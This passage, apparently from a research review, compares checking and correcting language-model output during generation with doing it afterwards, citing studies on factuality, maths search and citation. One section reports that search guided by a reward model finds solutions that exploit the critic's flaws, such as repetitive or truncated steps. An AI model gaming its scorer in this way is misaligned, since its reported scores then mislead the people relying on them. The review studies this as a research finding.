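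The best models have also become better at finding errors. GPT-5 scored 89.5 for recognising faulty olympiad proofs, as reported earlier, and the models that Huang and colleagues tested could not have matched that. The results from those older models therefore don't set a limit for current ones.

It is unclear whether another round of revision helps once a model has checked its work. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* includes reasoning models to examine this question, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models, including reasoning models, were less accurate when their self-correction was longer. Harder problems may cause both the extra length and the errors, so this doesn't show that stopping sooner would help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) studies the question task by task and treats correction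 with tools or other models separately, because success with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

### When the critique is right and the revision still fails

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 50 revisions per model and found that GPT-4 followed 92% of the critique's points, but a fine-tuned Llama 2 model followed 69%.

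Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, describe three ways a model can fail when it receives a correction in conversation. It may ignore the correction and repeat its earlier answer, apply the correction but make a new mistake in the reasoning that follows, or change something that was right. They suspect these failures happen because the model rewrites its whole response each time.

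Their alternative is to edit the faulty sentence directly, delete whatever depended on it and have the model continue from there. This is like regenerating from a known error, except that the system also supplies the corrected sentence. They compared direct editing with ordinary conversational feedback over ten turns, using three open models with four to eight billion parameters. On difficult science questions, Gemma 3 reached 53% accuracy with direct editing, almost twice its accuracy with feedback. Across the tests, direct editing used 79.1% fewer tokens than feedback.

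The team used logic puzzles to track what changed at each turn. Each puzzle is a grid with one correct value per cell, so a program could count the cells that a revision fixed, kept or spoiled. With ordinary feedback, the models followed corrections fairly well at first but also changed correct cells. In later turns, they kept more of the correct cells but became less willing to accept corrections. Direct editing remained more effective in the later turns and led the models to fix more errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

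These results describe the best case for the reviser. GPT-5-mini wrote the corrections for the maths and science questions using the correct solutions, and a program took the puzzle corrections from the answer grid. Direct editing also guarantees that the corrected sentence appears in the text, whereas a model corrected in conversation has to insert it itself. The experiment shows that the form of a correction matters, but not that a system can find the right one. The models were also small, and larger ones may handle conversational feedback better.

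### Deleting unsupported claims or rewriting them

A system can either remove an unsupported claim or repair it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared these options on 916 summaries, answers and descriptions that a detector had flagged for unsupported content. The first version of their system deleted every claim that failed the check. The second tried to replace the claim with text from the source and deleted it if that failed. The third tried a rewrite first, then a replacement, then deletion. Before accepting any new text, the system checked it for names, dates and numbers that were not in the source, then checked the claim again.

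Three judge models then evaluated the results. The table shows how much text each version kept and the share of answers each judge still marked as faulty. The 75% is calculated from separate figures for faulty and clean answers.

| Repair | Text kept | Faulty (Qwen 2.5) | Faulty (Llama 3.1) | Faulty (Gemma 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
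| Replace, otherwise delete | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite, otherwise replace or delete | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest faulty answers and the least text. However, the judges' estimates of the size of the effect differed greatly, and they were poor at recognising good answers. Human annotators had found no fault in 176 of the original answers, but Qwen labelled 74% of these faulty and Gemma 98%.

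This measure favors deletion because a judge marks an answer as faulty if it flags even one span as unsupported, and a shorter answer has fewer spans to flag. The answers averaged 8.7 claims. As a rough estimate, if Qwen flagged each claim independently, with a probability that gives the original 93.6%, deleting 38% of the claims at random would lower the share of answers marked faulty to about 82%. The actual share was 54.4%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of which claims to delete, but perhaps a third could have come from shortening the answers.

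The system also repaired far too much. Of the failed claims that the team could match to human annotations, only 40% overlapped a span that a person had marked as unsupported. As a result, it edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. The version that could rewrite failed claims still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014, more than half. It tried to rewrite 1,686 claims, and 913 of the rewrites passed the later checks. It replaced another 459 claims with source text.

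Keeping more text isn't always better. In one case, the replacement version swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambience for a sentence from the source about its confusing menu, and the measure of text kept counts those words as preserved. The study didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete, fluent or useful, so it can't show which version readers would prefer. Deletion makes more sense when a false statement could do serious harm, and rewriting when the claim is mostly right and the reader needs it.

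### Faults that appear only in a complete draft

The strongest reason to correct summaries and reports after they are finished is that some faults show only in the complete text. These include omissions, poor organisation, conflicts between distant passages, points repeated in different sections and too much space given to minor issues.

But a system can have the complete draft and still miss these faults. The checker in Mulakkayala and colleagues' system compares one claim at a time with the source, so it can't detect omissions. FactCorrector's network links claims to evidence but not directly to other claims, so it would catch two conflicting figures for a drug's effect only if it found evidence against one of them.

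To find omissions, a critic needs a list of what the text should cover. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues evaluate revisions partly by the share of relevant facts they cover. A critic could check a draft against the same kind of list and tell the reviser which facts to add. To find contradictions, the critic has to compare claims with one another. A report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, so a practical system would first group claims about the same quantity or event.

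A reviser should settle the report's coverage and structure before checking individual claims, because adding a missing section or moving an explanation creates new sentences and changes what old ones refer to. The reviser should also recheck any passage that a later revision changes.

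## Generation-time and post-hoc correction compared directly

A system that corrects each sentence as it appears may do better than one that corrects a finished draft because it acts earlier, but the difference could also come from a better critic, better evidence or more computation. An experiment to isolate the effect of timing would have to give both systems the same generator, critic, evidence and amount of computation.

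It would also have to count the correct content each system loses, since deleting true statements along with false ones can make a text look more accurate.

"Equal computation" can mean equal tokens or equal time. *SETS* (2025), a study of models that verify and correct their own answers, sets a budget, such as an average number of output tokens per question, and compares the methods at their best settings within it. But a method that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that lengthening one chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than voting among parallel solutions, yet voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast. Checking a finished draft has a similar speed advantage, because a system can check all the sentences at once.

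Five studies come close enough to this design to be useful. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, and Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, check factual text sentence by sentence. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, study step-by-step search and repeated revision on maths problems. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, insert corrections at different points in a chain of reasoning. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compare two times for adding citations. None of the five meets every condition:

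| Study | Post-hoc condition | Same generator | Same critic | Same evidence | Equal computation | Correct content lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney and colleagues | None | – | – | – | – | Partly measured |
| Kang and colleagues, main comparison | Yes | Yes | No | Same search engine | No, but times reported | Not measured |
| Snell and colleagues | Yes, without critiques | No | No | None used | Only within each method | Partly measured |
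| Lu and colleagues | None, all corrections come mid-chain | Yes | Yes, but wording varied | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Saxena and colleagues, versions with retrieval | Yes, for citations | Yes | No critic | Mostly | No, but times reported | Not applicable |

### Checking facts as the text is written

Varshney and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and judged the first five sentences of each. After every sentence, their system picks out the names, dates and other key concepts that the model was unsure about and searches the web for evidence on them. If a concept fails the check, the system repairs the sentence before the model writes the next one. This reduced the share of sentences with false or unverifiable content from 47.4% to 14.5%.

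The researchers compared this system with GPT-3.5 working alone, so the result shows that checking helped, but not whether checking during generation works better than checking afterward. They acknowledge that the same checks and repairs could run on a finished article, but argue that later sentences would then build on uncorrected ones.

The separate tests of checking and repair allow an estimate of what post-hoc correction, which was not tested, might have achieved. The check caught 86% of false sentences, and the repair fixed 57.6% of the false sentences it received. Applied to finished articles, those rates would leave about 25% of sentences false, including a few true sentences that the repair made false. Even if the check caught every false sentence, 20% of sentences would still be false after repair.

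The actual figure of 14.5% is lower, which fits the idea that early repairs prevent later errors. But the system can also put the search results for one sentence into the prompt for the next, so the model may have made fewer errors partly because it had more evidence. The estimate is also rough, because the paper's results imply two different figures for the share of flagged sentences that were false, 62% and 71%.

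Varshney and colleagues also found that a sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier sentence in the same article was false. They conclude that one false sentence leads to another. But a model that knows little about a topic will make several mistakes about it even if none causes the next. In one article, the system corrected a baseball pitcher's birthplace from Jupiter, Florida, to Austin, Texas. The wrong birthplace wouldn't obviously have led the model to get his career wrong.

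A smaller test partly separates the effect of evidence from that of checking. On 50 questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 got 54% wrong on its own, 38% wrong with search results in its prompt, and 26% wrong with a check after each step. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having search results, and the difference between the last two conditions is six questions.

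The check wrongly rejected 48% of true sentences, but the repair turned only about 3% of the true sentences it received into false ones. The 3% figure doesn't cover every kind of loss. In an article on "Harry S. Kennedy", the model wrote that he was the 35th US president, and the system changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but unrelated to the topic.

The system can also miss errors because it checks only the concepts that the model generates with low confidence. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models sometimes state falsehoods with high confidence. A post-hoc system that checked only low-confidence concepts would miss the same errors.

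### A real post-hoc competitor

EVER, a system by Kang and colleagues, also checks each sentence before the model writes the next. It labels each concept as true, false or lacking evidence. It corrects false concepts, rewrites sentences that lack evidence, and marks a sentence "not sure" if it still can't verify the rewrite.

The team compared it with RARR, an earlier method that searches for evidence and edits the text after it is finished. Both used the same language models and Google search. The models wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker measured the share of statements that were supported:

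| How the system used evidence | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 36.8% | 40.3% | 71.8% |
| Correction after writing (RARR) | 37.8% | 41.5% | 74.3% |
| Correction during writing (EVER) | 76.9% | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Evidence supplied before writing, no correction | 79.4% | 79.9% | 92.7% |
| Evidence supplied before writing, plus EVER | 86.4% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

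EVER did far better than RARR and was faster with GPT-3.5, taking 142 seconds per biography compared with RARR's 211. Kang and colleagues attribute the advantage to stopping early errors from accumulating. But RARR improved the unaided biographies by only one to three points, so it corrected little in this setup. FactCorrector's 20-point gain on a different dataset suggests that a post-hoc method can do much better.

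Another comparison in the same study suggests that results depend on the quality of the checking rather than its timing. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) has a model write a draft, ask itself questions about it and then revise it. With a 65-billion-parameter Llama model and no search, CoVe raised the share of supported statements from 55.9% to 71.4%. EVER, also without search, reached 72.9%, a lead of 1.5 points over a post-hoc method that also relied on the model questioning itself. The two CoVe figures come from another paper, so this comparison isn't tightly controlled either.

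Giving the two Llama models the evidence before they wrote worked slightly better than using EVER to correct each sentence after it was written, although the figure for the larger model comes from another paper. This also suggests that much of EVER's lead over the unaided models may come from access to evidence, which a good post-hoc system would have too.

Kang and colleagues don't report how many true statements either method removed, so some of the gain could come from leaving information out.

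### Searching and revising on maths problems

Snell and colleagues tested two ways of using extra computation on competition maths with PaLM 2. One was beam search guided by a process reward model. The other was sequential revision, in which a specially trained model writes one complete solution after another, with up to four previous attempts in its context.

They compared each method with generate-then-rank, or parallel sampling, using the same number of solutions. They also sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

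Beam search was clearly better than parallel sampling when the system could write only a few solutions. At larger budgets, up to 256 solutions, its advantage shrank and often disappeared. On the two easiest levels of difficulty, a bigger budget made beam search less accurate. On the third and fourth levels, it consistently beat parallel sampling, and on the hardest level, no method made much progress.

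The decline probably occurs because a thorough search finds solutions that exploit the critic's mistakes. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy problems, the model would often have found the right answer anyway, so more searching mostly adds chances to exploit the critic's mistakes. On harder problems, right solutions are rare, so the critic's guidance helps more.

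The critic also has to suit the generator. Snell and colleagues first trained one on PRM800K, the large set of human step labels for GPT-4 solutions described earlier. PaLM 2 easily produced flawed solutions that this critic scored highly, even when the critic was only used to choose among finished solutions, so the team had to train another critic on rollouts from PaLM 2.

Sequential revision narrowly beat parallel sampling overall. Using the whole budget to revise one line of attempts worked best on easy problems, while starting several independent solutions and revising each worked better on harder ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that revision helps when the first attempt is nearly right, and that hard problems more often need a different approach.

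When revising, the model also turned about 38% of right answers back into wrong ones, so the system had to keep every attempt and choose among them at the end. The model received its earlier attempts but no critique of them, so it had to find the errors itself.

The experiments did not compare step-by-step search and post-hoc revision on equal terms. The revising model had extra training that the searching model lacked, and the two methods used different reward models. The results therefore don't establish that search suits harder problems and revision suits easier ones.

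Choosing the best settings for each level of difficulty let both methods roughly match or beat parallel sampling with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

Later work supports the finding that no method is best in every case. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best way to use computation depends heavily on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

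### Inserting a correction earlier or later

Lu and colleagues came closest to varying only when the correction happened. Their questions were about RFCs, the numbered documents that specify how the internet works, so annotators could look up the right answers. In one chain of reasoning, the model misidentified RFC 3866 as a document about email headers, when it is about language tags in a directory protocol. It then compared several email standards and wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced no earlier document.

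The team took 40 chains with errors like this and located the first false statement in each. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a correction, which the team inserted before, at or after the false statement. They deleted the rest of the chain and had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model continue from the correction. Two experts reviewed each result.

Earlier corrections had more effect on the reasoning that followed, which is direct evidence that a model is easier to steer before it makes a mistake. Timing wasn't the only difference between the corrections, though, because o3 adapted the wording to each position. For example, a correction placed after the error read like a second thought, which may have changed how the model responded.

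Corrections seldom worked. The model accepted 72% of them, but only 22.5% removed the error from the outcome. Sometimes the model followed the correction and then made another false statement from memory. In other cases it rejected the correction and made new mistakes. Even a well-timed correction can't supply the other knowledge the model lacks.

Even the latest of these corrections came while the model was still reasoning, so none was post-hoc in the usual sense. A reviser with a finished answer could have replaced the false conclusion directly. The experiment therefore supports correcting a chain of reasoning early rather than late, but it doesn't show that either is better than revising the final answer.

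### Citations added during or after writing

Saxena and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of generation-time and post-hoc methods, but for adding citations rather than correcting statements. Both tasks require evidence, but adding a citation doesn't change the statement. If a report claims that a drug reduces risk by 30% and the source gives 13%, a citation system may attach the source or find nothing to attach, and in either case the false figure stays.

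The team tested several pairs of methods on four datasets. The fairest pair used the same Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and the same retrieval tools. One version wrote its citations along with the text, and the other added them to a draft. In each cell below, the first figure is for citing during writing and the second for citing afterwards:

| Dataset | Coverage | Recall | Precision | Seconds per item |
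|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions, short sources) | 34% / 62% | 26% / 28% | 42% / 44% | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (questions, long sources) | 58% / 78% | 17% / 9% | 16% / 10% | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80% / 81% | 30% / 28% | 27% / 27% | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 70% / 75% | 76% / 63% | 78% / 72% | 3.0 / 2.8 |

Citing after generation had higher coverage than citing during generation on all four datasets, and took longer on three. Its precision, the share of citations that were correct, was higher on ALCE, lower on LongBench-Cite and FEVER, and about the same on REASONS.

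Post-hoc citation's advantage in coverage is hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the share of the correct citations that appear in the response, and recall as the share of the correct citations that the system retrieves. These definitions sound almost identical, yet post-hoc citation had lower recall on three of the four datasets. Without a clearer account of the difference, it is uncertain whether post-hoc citation finds more of the right sources.

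The speed comparison came out differently for the team's more elaborate methods. On ALCE, a method that reasons about its citations while writing took 17.2 seconds, while one that retrieves and verifies them afterwards took 6.1 seconds. On FEVER, the reasoning method had 100% precision but only 27% coverage, while the post-hoc method had 83% precision and 74% coverage. These methods differ in much more than timing, so the results can't show whether it is better to handle citations during writing or afterwards.

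*C$^2$-Cite* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that citing during writing is an efficient single pass and post-hoc citation is a slower, two-stage process. The matched results in the table mostly agree, but the results for the elaborate methods on ALCE do not. Speed depends on how much work a method does as well as when it adds citations.

Two library experts also checked samples of the results by hand. They found adequate support for every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during generation. They found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 41% of the others. These figures are averages across all the methods, including the unmatched ones.

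### Why the results disagree

Checking during writing looks much better than post-hoc checking for biographies, about equal when the comparison is CoVe, and mixed for citations. This may be partly because tasks differ in how much an early mistake affects later text. A false step in a proof can invalidate everything after it, but a missing citation in the first paragraph does little to change the second, so a citation system loses little by checking afterward.

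Suppose a false statement leads to three more, and a critic has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. If the critic checks the first statement as it appears, the text avoids all four errors 80% of the time. If the critic reads the finished draft and a reviser repairs only the errors it caught, the text ends up free of all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A reviser who rewrote everything from the first error found would get back to 80%, but would have to write more. If nothing depended on the first statement, checking during generation and repairing afterward would both reach 80% without that extra rewriting.

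But dependence between errors doesn't explain all of EVER's lead over RARR. The facts in a biography are fairly independent, while the steps in answering a multi-part question build on one another, so early checking should help more with multi-part questions. Yet EVER led RARR by 20 to 39 points on biographies and by only 8 points on HotpotQA, which consists of multi-part questions. On HotpotQA, EVER led CRITIC, another post-hoc method, by 2 points, although the CRITIC result comes from a different paper. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that RARR was poor at correcting biographies.

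The quality of the critic probably accounts for more of the disagreement than timing does. It explains why EVER and CoVe had similar results, and why PaLM 2 could exploit a critic trained on GPT-4's solutions. Critic quality matters differently during a search, because the system applies the critic's judgement repeatedly, which magnifies its mistakes. A post-hoc critic that checks one draft once gives the generator fewer chances to exploit a flaw in its scoring.

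Differences in compute budget explain some of the remaining disagreement. Beam search beat parallel sampling with a small budget and often lost to it with a large one, so two teams using different budgets could reach opposite conclusions about the same method. The factuality studies report no measure of computation beyond running time, and a post-hoc system that finishes sooner could use the remaining time for another round of checks.

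### Systems that combine both

A system could check sentences during writing and review the whole text afterwards, so the choice between the two is partly artificial.

The available results show that some combinations work. Supplying evidence before writing and then checking each sentence with EVER produced better biographies than either method alone, though for GPT-3.5 the gain over EVER alone was only 1.3 points. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the attribution methods that draw on outside sources retrieve them before writing and 18% look for them afterwards, so many systems would already have evidence when a check began. In maths, Snell and colleagues got their best results on harder problems by mixing independent attempts with revision. An experiment described earlier found that combining step-by-step guidance with a vote among the finished solutions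 worked better than either alone.

None of these experiments combines sentence-level checks during writing with a review of the whole text afterwards. Testing the combination would require four conditions: no correction, correction during writing, correction afterwards, and both. All four would need the same critic and the same total computation. If computation weren't equal, the combined system could do better simply because it checks everything twice.

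The five studies also provide little evidence about long prose. Varshney and colleagues judged only the first five sentences of each article, and Saxena and colleagues limited new text to 256 tokens. Lu and colleagues studied chains of reasoning that averaged between about 1,000 and 1,400 tokens, but these led to short answers about technical documents. None of the five compares early and late correction on a report of several thousand words, where an early mistake can affect more text and a final review has more errors to find.
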